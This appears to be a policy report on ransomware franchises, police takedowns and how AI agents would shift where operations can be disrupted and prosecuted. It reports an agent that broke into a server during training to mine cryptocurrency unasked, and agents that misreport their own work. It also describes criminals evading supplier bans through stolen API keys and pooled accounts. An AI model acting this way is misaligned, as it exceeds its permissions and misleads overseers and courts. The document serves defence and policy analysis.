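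Police actions did not keep new operators out of the market. At least 21 new programmes advertised openly for affiliates after May 2024. Recorded Future found 34 new leak sites in the last eight months of 2024 and 60 in the first nine months of 2025, a rise from about four a month to nearly seven.

Suppliers can also recover. In May 2025 police disrupted Lumma, a widely sold program for stealing passwords. Its customers were alarmed because police had openly targeted them as well as the developers. Several forum users concluded that the only safe option was to write their own malware. By the end of August, Lumma's sellers were advertising it again.

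### Protection in Russia

Western police can seize servers in many countries, but they usually cannot arrest an operator who stays in Russia. Recorded Future argues that Russia protects cybercriminals who are useful to the state and acts against them when they become a political embarrassment.

Cryptex is its main example. About a week after the Western seizure, Russian investigators announced their own case, with nearly 100 arrests and $16 million in seized roubles. They could hardly have prepared so large an operation in a week, so they had probably known about the business for some time.

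The alleged leaders of Conti have had much less trouble. In 2025 German police added four more suspected members of Conti and the related Trickbot group to Europe's most-wanted list, including Vitalii Kovalev, whom they accuse of leading Conti. Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four. Leaked chats suggest that some senior members passed information to Russian intelligence services or paid for protection, whereas a laundering service has little to offer those services. This evidence is partly anecdotal, and bribes or rivalry between Russian agencies could also explain the difference in treatment.

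Even an arrest in Russia may not lead to prison. In January 2022, Russia's security service raided REvil members after the United States asked for arrests, according to ITPro's *Latest arrest places LockBit firmly in the crosshairs of international cyber police*. Recorded Future reports that REvil members later received suspended sentences.

Criminals convicted in the West are also sometimes released early. The United States released Vladislav Klyushin and Roman Seleznev in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, and Alexander Vinnik in February 2025. None of the three ran a ransomware franchise, but Vinnik had admitted to laundering billions of dollars. A well-connected criminal may reasonably hope to be released in the same way.

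### Operators, affiliates and suppliers

Recent actions have reached all three parts of the business.

| Target | Actions in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operators and their staff | Israel extradited Rostislav Panev, an alleged LockBit developer, to the United States; Spanish and German authorities dismantled KillSec |
| Affiliates | American courts sentenced three BlackCat affiliates, including Angelo Martino in July 2026 |
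| Suppliers | American courts sentenced the access broker Aleksei Volkov and the negotiator Deniss Zolotarjovs; police in Kyiv arrested the alleged administrator of the XSS forum; the United States and Britain sanctioned Aeza, a Russian hosting company; the FBI seized the RAMP forum |

Arresting one affiliate rarely hurts the franchise. After police arrested a LockBit affiliate in June 2023, the group named another 672 victims in the eight months before Operation Cronos. An operator with nearly 200 affiliates can easily replace one, and it has paid that affiliate nothing in advance. The arrest still removes a criminal and may yield evidence about others.

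Police actions against suppliers have had mixed results, although losing a supplier should do more harm because suppliers serve more customers. In June 2021 police arrested six people who had allegedly laundered money for Cl0p. The group had named 66 victims before the arrests and named 464 afterwards. It presumably found other launderers.

Aeza suffered more, although the first to act against it were Russian police, who arrested its chief executive and a co-founder in April 2025, apparently because the company hosted an online drug market. Customers complained of outages and frozen payments, and rival hosts offered them what Recorded Future calls "refugee services". The United States imposed sanctions in July and Britain did so in September. Aeza then moved part of its network to companies in Serbia and Britain.

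ZeroFox's *FBI Seizes Dark Web Forum RAMP* (2026) described RAMP as the only known dark-web forum that still allowed ransomware franchises, and predicted a slight, short-lived downturn in attacks after the FBI seized it in January. Any downturn was too small to stand out in the number of victims that groups listed, which was 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026, the second-highest first-quarter total, and 2,139 in the second quarter. The forum's database, which ZeroFox thought police probably controlled, may have been more valuable than any drop in attacks.

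### Do takedowns only scatter the affiliates?

Check Point argued in late 2025 that takedowns reduce ransomware attacks only briefly, because police mostly target servers and core teams. The brand disappears, but its affiliates stay free and either join another group or start one. Check Point's figures for the following year show more groups and far more victims.

| Quarter | Active groups | Victims listed | Share of the ten largest groups |
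|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 85 | About 1,600 | 56% |
| January to March 2026 | More than 70 | 2,122 | 71% |
| April to June 2026 | 91 or 93 | 2,139 | Well over half |
| July to September 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% |

Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) reported 85 groups, a record at the time. Its *State of Ransomware Q2 2026* reported 93 groups for the second quarter of 2026, while the next report gave 91 for the same quarter.

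Check Point is clearly right that takedowns have not reduced the number of listed victims for long. LockBit's recruitment jumped in the month of the BlackCat raid, which suggests that affiliates can move easily. It is less clear that police caused the fragmentation, because affiliates scatter whenever a large programme fails, whether or not police closed it. The ten largest groups had 71% of victims in early 2025, a year after Cronos. Their share fell to 56% after RansomHub went offline in April 2025, then returned to 71% in early 2026. No police operation closed RansomHub. Its members blamed a rival, DragonForce, and many of its affiliates probably went to Qilin, whose victim count nearly doubled.

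The number of groups is also inflated. A group calling itself Babuk 2.0 appeared in January 2025 and listed 64 victims, but FunkSec, RansomHub or LockBit had already listed 56 of them. Recorded Future thinks the group mostly republishes old data.

The fall in ransom payments is better evidence that the police actions helped. Chainalysis's estimate of total payments fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2025, even as the number of ransomware brands grew. Police broke into both BlackCat and LockBit during that period. If affiliates had simply moved to other brands and been just as successful, payments should have held steady or risen.

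There were other changes in those years, including better backups, and the 2025 figure may rise as analysts connect more addresses to ransomware. But when police exposed LockBit's false promises to delete data, they directly added to victims' distrust, which is one likely cause of the fall. Scattered affiliates also have to work under names that victims don't know. A takedown may therefore reduce what criminals earn from each attack even if it does not reduce the number of attacks.

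### Which results depended on affiliates being people?

Much of Cronos's effect came from fear. A personal message at login, a published username and a rumour about an informer matter only to somebody who could go to prison. These tactics would work just as well on an affiliate who uses AI agents, because he is still a person who needs to hide his identity. They would have no effect on agents that an operator runs directly, although they could still frighten the operator and his staff.

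Police can usually arrest affiliates only if they live in or travel to a country where they can be arrested. The American BlackCat affiliates were easy to reach, but most people who work from Russia are not. An operator who replaced affiliates abroad with software run at home would leave police with fewer people to arrest.

Police can also persuade affiliates to become informers. Operation Endgame's videos invited criminals to inform on each other, and operators now spend time and money on keeping out police who pose as recruits. It is unclear how many affiliates have informed, so suspicion may have hurt the franchises more than the informers have. An operator without affiliates could drop most of these precautions.

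A franchise with a damaged reputation can lose affiliates to rival programmes. LockBit could replace its servers within days but had no way to make experienced affiliates return when other franchises wanted them. If the affiliates were AI agents, hearing that the operator was a police informant would not make them leave.

Several results did not depend on affiliates. Police could seize servers, freeze money and give victims decryption keys no matter who had carried out the attacks. They could also name Khoroshev and show victims that LockBit kept their data. But Trend Micro believes that LockBit would have recovered quickly from an ordinary seizure of its servers, and that the attack on its business model did the lasting harm. If LockBit had run its own agents in February 2024, Khoroshev would still have faced victims who no longer believed him, but he would not have needed to win back any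 affiliates.

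## Where could an agent-run operation be interrupted?

If operators replaced affiliates with AI agents, police would lose much of their power to disrupt ransomware through fear and distrust. They would gain a new disruption point, because whoever owns the computers running the language model can switch it off. This would be much less useful against open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers. Most of the other disruption points would remain, since the operation would still need access to victims' networks, victims willing to pay, and a way to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money.

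### The six stages of an operation

The table below compares each arrangement with a franchise whose affiliates don't use AI. A disruption point "grows" if police, companies or victims could do more damage there than they can now, and "weakens" if they could do less. The ratings are judgements, and those for operator-run agents are the least certain because the operators known to have AI tools have mostly given them to affiliates.

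| Stage | Agent-equipped affiliate | Operator-run agents | Independent agent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Stays: police can still pose as affiliates or frighten real ones | Weakens: the operator needs only a small staff | Weakens: he doesn't join a franchise |
| Access | Stays: he finds or buys it as before | Grows: the operator has to find or buy all of it | Stays: he finds or buys it himself |
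| Intrusion | Grows: a model supplier can cut him off | Grows most: a model supplier can stop every attack at once | Grows: a model supplier can stop his whole operation |
| Negotiation | Stays: he still relies on the operator's brand and leak site | Stays: the brand and leak site are as exposed as before | Weakens: seizing his leak site affects only him |
| Payment | Stays: the partners still split the ransom | Stays: there is no split to trace, but one seizure can take everything | Stays: there is no split to trace, but one seizure can take everything |
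| Laundering | Stays: each partner launders a share | Grows: the operator has to launder the whole ransom | Stays: many affiliates already do this for themselves |

Police would lose most at the recruitment stage, because they could no longer pose as applicants or turn affiliates against the operator. Someone who runs agents independently doesn't need to recruit either, but arresting him probably ends the operation, whereas a franchise can easily replace an affiliate.

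An operator that ran its own agents would need access for every attack. If it bought that access from a few brokers, the arrest of one would hurt it more than before. Agents that can break in by themselves, as they did in the card thefts, would reduce this dependence. But Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware* predicts that in the near term people will still choose the targets, buy access, negotiate and publish the stolen data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that people also kept control of choosing targets and making money in the hacking operations it investigated.

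Leak sites also remain a disruption point, because anyone who threatens to publish data needs somewhere to put it. An attacker can run one without a franchise, as one politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report did. Seizing a single attacker's site disrupts fewer people than seizing a franchise's site, which hurts everyone who attacks under its name.

### What model suppliers have done

A model supplier receives its users' instructions, so it can sometimes spot an attack before police or the victim can. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 560 accounts (67%) wanted help writing malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used a model to move between machines inside a network. Suppliers therefore often have a chance to act before there is a victim.

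That chance may be shrinking. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, partly because more users wanted help during live attacks. Better detection may also explain part of the increase. The ratings measure how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack succeeded, and the sample included only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify what they did.

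AI suppliers usually respond to misuse by banning the accounts involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam and propaganda networks as well as hacking ones. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts used to develop malware. It linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. Suppliers may find operators as well as affiliates among their users. For example, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes somebody selling AI-generated ransomware as a service.

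Suppliers can also block a request as it arrives. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic does this on its most capable models for requests involving tasks such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking on its Claude Fable and Mythos models. All the hackers it described used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This suggests the safeguards help, although the report could not include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

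Warning victims may disrupt an operation more than banning the hackers' accounts, because a victim that learns of a theft early can shut the hackers out, while banned hackers may continue with another model. Anthropic found several hackers, whom it suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates, using Claude to steal data for extortion. In one case, agents did nearly all the work, and the hackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted authorities, other companies and victims.

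Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) says that Google also disables accounts and works with police "when appropriate", but doesn't say how often that is.

It is unclear how long a ban keeps anyone out. Neither Anthropic's September report nor Google's May report covers how soon banned users return. OpenAI has described one group that came back, a propaganda operation that was probably Russian. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers linked to China trying to automate account creation and pooling accounts from several suppliers. Those hackers were not ransomware crews, but losing one account would hardly disrupt a ransomware crew that did the same.

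A ban by one AI company may stop only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that offenders may use different models at different points in their work. AI companies could disrupt more of an operation by telling each other whom they have banned.

### Stolen access to models

Criminals who can't keep an account of their own can use somebody else's. Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a code the supplier uses to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can sell it or use it to run agents at the customer's expense, and the activity appears to come from the customer.

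Stolen keys make the supplier's job harder. The supplier can't simply ban the account, because the account belongs to a paying customer whose own software may depend on it. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The politically motivated hacker who ran his own leak site worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of his 42 targets. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

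Thieves who make heavy use of stolen LLM access give themselves away through the victim's bill. In *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, Sugue (2026) reports that Google and its incident-response business Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that some victims had lost $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access.

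A spending limit would presumably have stopped those thieves much sooner, but it would be less useful against someone who ran up only small charges. The card thief's scans cost about $25 each, and a large company might not notice a few dozen of them on its bill.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes underground markets for stolen logins to AI models. David mentions a service that Google believes runs on stolen keys and that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found criminals selling an autonomous hacking tool powered by stolen keys.

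Buying model access from resellers brings back some of the trust problems that agents were supposed to remove. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Police who can no longer spread suspicion among affiliates might be able to spread it among the buyers of stolen access.

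### Models that nobody can switch off

Bans, blocked requests and cancelled keys work only if the criminal uses a supplier's computers, so they do not stop him from running an open-weight model himself. This is the most serious limit on what suppliers can do, and better detection would not remove it.

In the AI Security Institute's tests, open-weight models trail the leading models at hacking by only about half a year. If the gap stays that size, suppliers' safeguards can keep a given level of skill away from criminals for about that long. After that, anyone with suitable computers can get the same skill from an open-weight model without going through a supplier. The delay is useful if software makers and potential victims use it to fix their weaknesses.

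The delay may be somewhat longer in practice. Soon after the first JADEPUFFER attack, Aaron Walton of Expel said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models needed a lot of expertise and computing power. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* quotes this view but also reports that criminals can buy altered models and hacking services. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed cheap, capable open models as one cause of the rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the obstacle Walton described is probably shrinking.

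The market for stolen keys also suggests that criminals still prefer commercial models, perhaps because the models are better or just because somebody else pays for the computing. If the main attraction is the free computing, making keys harder to steal would push some criminals towards open models without stopping them.

An open-weight model still has to run on something. The most capable ones need powerful graphics processors, which many criminals would have to rent.

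| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| With a supplier, on the criminal's own account | The supplier | He may open another account |
| With a supplier, on a stolen key | The supplier or the key's owner | His use may look like the owner's |
| On rented computers | The hosting company | It may not know what its customers are running, or may not care |
| In a victim's cloud account | The victim or the cloud company | Somebody has to notice |
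| On the criminal's own computers | Police, by seizing them | They have to find the computers, which may be in Russia |

SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google in which an intruder got into a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and asked for a larger allowance of graphics hardware. The cloud company could step in when it sees a sudden request like that.

No supplier or hosting company can cut off a criminal who runs the agents on his own computers. The operation could still be interrupted through its people, its access to victims' networks, its leak site or its money, or by the victim's own defences.

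### The records agents leave

Agents that work on a long campaign need to keep notes. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose agents saved target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions so that they could pick up in one session where they had stopped in the last. If police seized a server holding similar notes from a ransomware group, they could warn the intended victims and get the stolen logins cancelled. At present, police might need an informer to get this information.

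Criminals have often been careless with such records, as the Aurora affiliate and the card thief were. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate revealed the address of one of his servers and the access codes for several of his automated Telegram accounts. Axios reports that other attackers have left their prompts inside malware.

An affiliate's server would contain information about his own victims and perhaps his dealings with the operator, but little about anyone else's attacks, unlike the logs of agents run by the operator.

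### Getting the money out

An agent-run operation would still collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, and most criminals would still eventually want to spend the money elsewhere. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that no single company runs a network such as Bitcoin, so nobody can normally cancel a payment or freeze the address that receives it. Governments have more power over the businesses where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or other cryptocurrencies. They can require these businesses to identify their customers and block suspicious transfers.

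Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of something else, usually the dollar. They offer another opportunity to interrupt an operation because their issuers can often freeze them. Bitcoin has no issuer, so investigators may have to wait until a launderer converts the ransom into a stablecoin or sends it to an exchange.

All of these controls have gaps. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges barely check their customers or operate from countries with little regulation, that mixing services hide where money came from, and that stablecoins remain popular with launderers even though issuers can freeze them. They also give a general warning that agents with access to cryptocurrency could learn to avoid the controls, but there is no known case of an agent laundering a ransom.

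An operator that ran its own agents would depend more heavily on cash-out services. It would have to launder all of a $1 million ransom, while an operator that takes a 20% commission launders only $200,000. A frozen account or a dishonest launderer could therefore cost it five times as much. However, investigators would lose a useful clue, because an operator without affiliates would not split its ransoms. The regular 80/20 split helped researchers follow LockBit's commissions to its administrators.

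Closing a cash-out service rarely stops a group for good, as Cl0p's case showed, but it does force the group to find another launderer it can trust.

### What defenders gain and lose

The main change for defenders is that they have less time to interrupt an attack. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers whose agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of logins, all in less than six hours. A company whose security staff work only during the day could miss an attack like that from start to finish.

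Recognising known malware also becomes less useful. When a security company learns to detect a piece of malware, the attacker normally needs time to replace it. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. A ransomware group with the same system could replace its tools with little effort. But it would still have to copy large amounts of data or lock many files, and defenders can watch for those actions whichever program carries them out.

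Agents mostly use familiar techniques. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new one. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported on a system that attacked software flaws without human input, but those flaws already had fixes. Organisations that install updates promptly would have been protected, although they now have less time to do so.

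In one exception, Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered criminals planning a mass attack through a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about, and it is highly confident that they had used AI to find it. Google warned the maker, which may have prevented the attack. No update existed yet, but attackers needed a valid login to use the flaw, so protecting passwords would have helped.

Backups work as well against an agent as against a person, and they become more valuable if agents sometimes lose decryption keys. But intruders must not be able to reach the backups. The politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report tampered with one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would let him back in. Backups also don't protect against a threat to publish stolen data.

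Agents often explain what they are doing, as JADEPUFFER's agent did in its comments. The program Google found, which was meant for the planned mass attack, contained long, tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. Investigators can use text like this to learn what the attacker wanted and to recognize that a model wrote the code. But it mostly helps after the attack, and future models may write less of it.

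Defenders might detect an agent sooner by its pace. The timing of commands pointed to an agent in both the 3AM and JADEPUFFER attacks. But researchers noticed this when they reviewed the attacks, so neither case shows that an alarm based on pace would have worked in time. Ordinary administrative software also works quickly, so speed alone would cause false alarms. Speed combined with adaptation may be a better sign, since an agent changes a failed command instead of repeating it as a simple script would.

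Alarms designed to detect agents would still miss some of the worst attacks. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported.

If an alarm goes off, defenders have to act on it within minutes or hours. They may have to let their own software suspend an account or disconnect a machine before a person has looked at the evidence. This would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and a hospital might reasonably decide not to let a program disconnect the machines that keep patients alive.

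## What would investigators and prosecutors have to do differently?

A person who uses AI agents to break into a company and extort money is as guilty as one who does the work by hand. But he may have no accomplices, and recent American ransomware prosecutions have depended heavily on them. Investigators would have to build more of each case from computer records, many of them held abroad, and put more effort into cutting off the money.

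### What an arrested affiliate gives a case

An arrested affiliate could testify against everyone he worked with. American prosecutors can ask a court for a shorter sentence if he gives them substantial help, so he has a reason to talk. He may also have a working login to the operator's panel, which police can use to investigate the franchise from the inside.

The BlackCat case shows how one suspect can strengthen the case against another. Security Affairs' *Two U.S. cybersecurity professionals plead guilty in BlackCat/Alphv ransomware case* reports that Ryan Goldberg allegedly told the FBI that a co-conspirator had recruited him to "ransom some companies" and get out of debt. Goldberg's confession gave prosecutors a possible witness against this man, probably Angelo Martino, whom the FBI had apparently already raided but nobody had yet charged. Goldberg and their other partner, Kevin Martin,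 pleaded guilty in December 2025. Martino pleaded guilty on 14 April 2026, according to the US Department of Justice.

Some affiliates are also easier to arrest than their operators. *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* (Greig, 2026) describes Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian who attacked companies for the Nefilim franchise while living in Barcelona. Spain arrested and extradited him, and an American court sentenced him to 70 months in prison in October 2026. But Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to run Nefilim, is still free despite an $11 million reward.

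Police do best when they both arrest a productive affiliate and obtain the operator's records. In January 2021 Canadian police arrested Sebastien Vachon-Desjardins, an affiliate of NetWalker. The Record's *NetWalker ransomware affiliate sentenced to seven years in prison* reports that the judge thought his early guilty plea had spared the authorities years of investigation. He also helped them identify victims and losses. Sophos reports that a NetWalker server held records of about 100 affiliates and $40 million in ransoms, more than half of which ($21.5 million) came from Vachon-Desjardins's victims.

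An AI agent can't give evidence in return for a shorter sentence, but the human staff of an operator that ran its own agents still could. Rostislav Panev, the alleged LockBit developer, admitted that the group had paid him for his work, and the US Department of Justice says his account matched transfers investigators had traced.

### Conspiracy needs a second person

Agreeing to commit a crime is itself a crime, called conspiracy. All three BlackCat affiliates pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort, and Stryzhak also pleaded guilty to conspiracy. A man involved with Conti was charged with conspiracy too (US Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy*, 2026).

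A conspiracy charge suits franchises because it covers people who never touched the victim's network. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision, *Pinkerton v. United States*, each conspirator can be guilty of crimes that the others foreseeably commit in carrying out the plan. American prosecutors can also often use what one conspirator said during the scheme as evidence against the rest.

Somebody who works only with AI agents has nobody to conspire with, because American federal courts require at least two people who both mean to commit the crime. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that an agreement with a government informer who secretly intends to stop the crime doesn't count as a conspiracy.

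Many US states have a looser, "unilateral" rule, based on the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under this rule, only the defendant's intentions matter. In *State v. St. Christopher* (1975), Minnesota's highest court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a man who had asked his cousin to help him kill his mother, although the cousin had gone to the police and never meant to help.

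The unilateral rule wouldn't cover someone who plans a crime with an AI agent, because the code requires an agreement with "another person" and software isn't a person. This is so even though the agent's lack of a guilty mind wouldn't matter under the rule. A state that wanted to cover agreements with AI agents would probably have to change its law.

English law reaches the same result for a different reason. The Criminal Law Act 1977 requires an agreement with another person, and the agreement doesn't count if the only other person is under ten, the age of criminal responsibility. If a child that young can't be the second conspirator, a program presumably can't be either.

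Two people who use agents can still conspire with each other. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a study of how English criminal law would treat crimes involving AI agents, notes that conspirators may have little or no contact. An operator and an affiliate who let software handle all their messages would still have an agreement if each knew what the other wanted. Prosecutors could therefore still bring a conspiracy charge against affiliates who use agents and operators who have staff, and would lose it only against someone who works alone.

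### One person can still commit the crime

Without a conspiracy charge, prosecutors could still bring the main charges, which need only one offender. The BlackCat affiliates pleaded guilty under the Hobbs Act, an American law that sets the same 20-year maximum for extortion, attempted extortion and conspiracy to extort, so a lone extortionist could face the same penalty. American law also has separate offences for breaking into computers, damaging them and threatening to do so for money.

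In England, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 seems to fit AI agents well despite its age. Its basic offence is causing a computer to perform any function, intending to access a program or data without permission. Under that wording, a person who sets an agent to break into a company's network commits the offence as soon as the agent starts, even if it never gets in. The maximum sentence is only two years in prison, but blackmail carries up to 14.

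Prosecutors would often have to wait longer before they could charge someone. In England, two people who agree to attack a hospital commit a crime by agreeing, while a person who plans the same attack alone has to go further, for example by starting the agent or taking a step that counts as an attempt. Prosecutors would also lose the leverage they have when several defendants each wonder whether the others will plead guilty first.

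### When an agent does more than its user asked

Krook describes a "responsibility gap", in which an AI agent commits a crime and the law can't hold anybody responsible. He sets out five scenarios and asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and anyone the agent hires would be liable in each. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, and nine are no.

The gap is much smaller for ransomware than it looks from these numbers. Five of the nine negative answers are for the agent itself, which can't be guilty of anything under current law. The one clear yes is for a user who deliberately directs an agent to commit a crime, as almost any ransomware attacker would.

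The case is harder when an extortionist's agent commits a worse crime than he planned. Krook suggests that the user would be liable if he foresaw the worse crime as a possible result, but relies on a 1985 decision, *Chan Wing-siu*, that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence that an accomplice intended the crime, so accomplices are harder to convict under English law than Krook says.

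That may not help the extortionist, because these rules apply to one person helping another. A court would more likely treat the agent as his tool and ask what he intended or risked. Recklessness is enough for some offences, including one under the Computer Misuse Act, which covers someone who knowingly causes an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will stop a computer from working properly. If his agent shuts down the systems of a hospital he never meant to target, he will struggle to argue that it was only a mistake.

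An extortionist might escape liability if his agent committed an unrelated crime that he never considered. Krook cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that broke into a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. But the extortionist would still face charges for the attack he ordered.

### People who sell agents, and people whom agents hire

Someone who sells agents for ransomware attacks can be guilty even if they never learn who the victims are. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it to break into or damage a computer. The maximum sentence is two years, which is low for someone who equips hundreds of attackers.

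Prosecutors can also charge him with assisting the attacks. Krook, citing a 2006 Law Commission report, says that English law generally punishes a helper only if the crime goes ahead. Parliament closed this gap with the Serious Crime Act 2007, which can make assisting a crime an offence even if nobody commits it. The penalty is usually the same as for the crime itself.

An ordinary model supplier knows that some of its users are criminals, but to be an accomplice it would have to know the essential facts of the crime and intend to help. Krook would go further and hold AI companies strictly liable for serious harm to society, so they could be guilty without intending the harm or being careless. He compares this to the rules for chemical plants that leak.

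Krook partly accepts the objection that companies already try to stop people from getting around their safeguards and nobody knows how to stop them completely. For ransomware, strict liability would also fall hardest on companies that keep records and ban criminals, and might do nothing about an open-weight model from a developer outside the country's jurisdiction. Krook's other proposal, a new offence of deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, would add little against extortionists who are already committing more serious crimes, and it could expose honest researchers to prosecution.

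Agents can also hire people. Krook discusses RentAHuman, a website where AI agents offer people money for errands. One agent asked for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. A ransomware group could use such a site to find somebody to visit an office or collect cash.

Whether the hired person is guilty depends on what he knows. English law calls someone an "innocent agent" if another person uses him to commit a crime without his knowledge. Krook's example is *Saunders & Archer*, an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband and not the wife. But somebody who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance.

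Each person an AI agent hires gives investigators a lead. That person can describe the job, and the website used to hire them may have records of who paid for it. Police could also answer the agent's job advertisements themselves, which would restore some of the undercover work they lose when operators stop recruiting affiliates. But a person hired by software may never have dealt with the criminal behind it.

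### Records in place of a witness

With fewer accomplices to question, investigators would need more from three kinds of record.

| Record | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplier's records | What the user asked for, when, and from which account | They may lead to a stolen account, and don't exist for a model he runs himself |
| The agent's own logs | Which victims it attacked and what it did | Police have to find the computer, and the agent's reports may be false |
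| Payment records | Who received the ransom and where it went | They show a wallet, not a person |

A supplier's records can be better evidence of intent than an accomplice's memory, because they contain the defendant's own instructions. They could rebut his claim that he asked for a lawful security test and the agent went too far. Krook cites a copyright case, *New York Times v. Microsoft*, to suggest that courts can order companies to preserve chat logs. That order, issued to OpenAI in a civil dispute, shows that a company can keep such logs under a court order, but not how a criminal court would treat them.

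Prosecutors would have to treat an agent's logs with more care, because agents often misreport their own work. If an agent reports that it copied a company's payroll, prosecutors should check this against the commands it ran and the victim's network traffic records. An agent wouldn't lie out of a grudge or to get a shorter sentence, as a human affiliate might, but its false report can still mislead a jury.

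Payments between partners can also identify an attacker. Phobos, another franchise, told each affiliate to pay for decryption keys through its own cryptocurrency wallet, according to the US Department of Justice. Such a wallet can connect a series of attacks to one affiliate. An operator with no affiliates makes no such payments, so investigators would have to follow the ransom itself until it reached a business that knew its customer's name.

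None of these records identifies the person at the keyboard. Investigators found Vachon-Desjardins partly by linking the email addresses behind his forum accounts to his other online activity. This kind of work would matter more in finding a lone attacker, because no partner could give police his name.

### How to get records from another country

Suppose that an agent attacks a British company and the evidence is with an American model supplier. British police would go through roughly these steps:

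1. **Preserve the records.** Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, they can ask the American authorities to have the data kept for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request.
2. **Go directly to the company if possible.** A British judge can order a company in the United States to produce data for a serious crime, under an agreement between the two countries that took effect in October 2022. The order can't target Americans or people in the United States.
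3. **Otherwise, ask the American government.** British officials send a request to the US Department of Justice, which applies to an American court if it needs a warrant. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that such requests took about ten months on average.
4. **Repeat the process.** The supplier's records may point to a hosting company or cryptocurrency exchange in a third country, which needs a request of its own.

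The agreement on direct orders applies to companies that let the public communicate or process data by computer, so it probably covers model suppliers. The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation creates a similar system and gives companies ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

This is still slow compared with attacks that take a few hours. The first step is therefore the most urgent, and police can take it only if the victim reports the attack quickly. These steps help little if the records are on the criminal's own computer in Russia, which has not joined the Budapest Convention.

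### Should AI companies have to report criminals?

Some suppliers already tell the authorities about attacks they discover, mostly by choice. Concern about violence has prompted most proposals to require more reporting. In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill includes protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. These protocols would not naturally cover ransomware.

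After media reports that ChatGPT had coached the person responsible for a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija notes that he may have meant the existing bill or a new one (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

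The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes a broader duty. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, including some that disrupt critical infrastructure. An attack that closed a power station might qualify, but a developer probably wouldn't have to report a criminal it banned before he did any damage, although the records of his activity could be just as useful to police.

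A duty aimed at ransomware could be fairly narrow. For example, a supplier might have to warn the victim and preserve the records whenever it bans an account for attacking an identifiable organisation. The number of cases looks manageable, since Anthropic's study of a year's bans covered fewer than a thousand accounts, and many of those users had not reached a victim.

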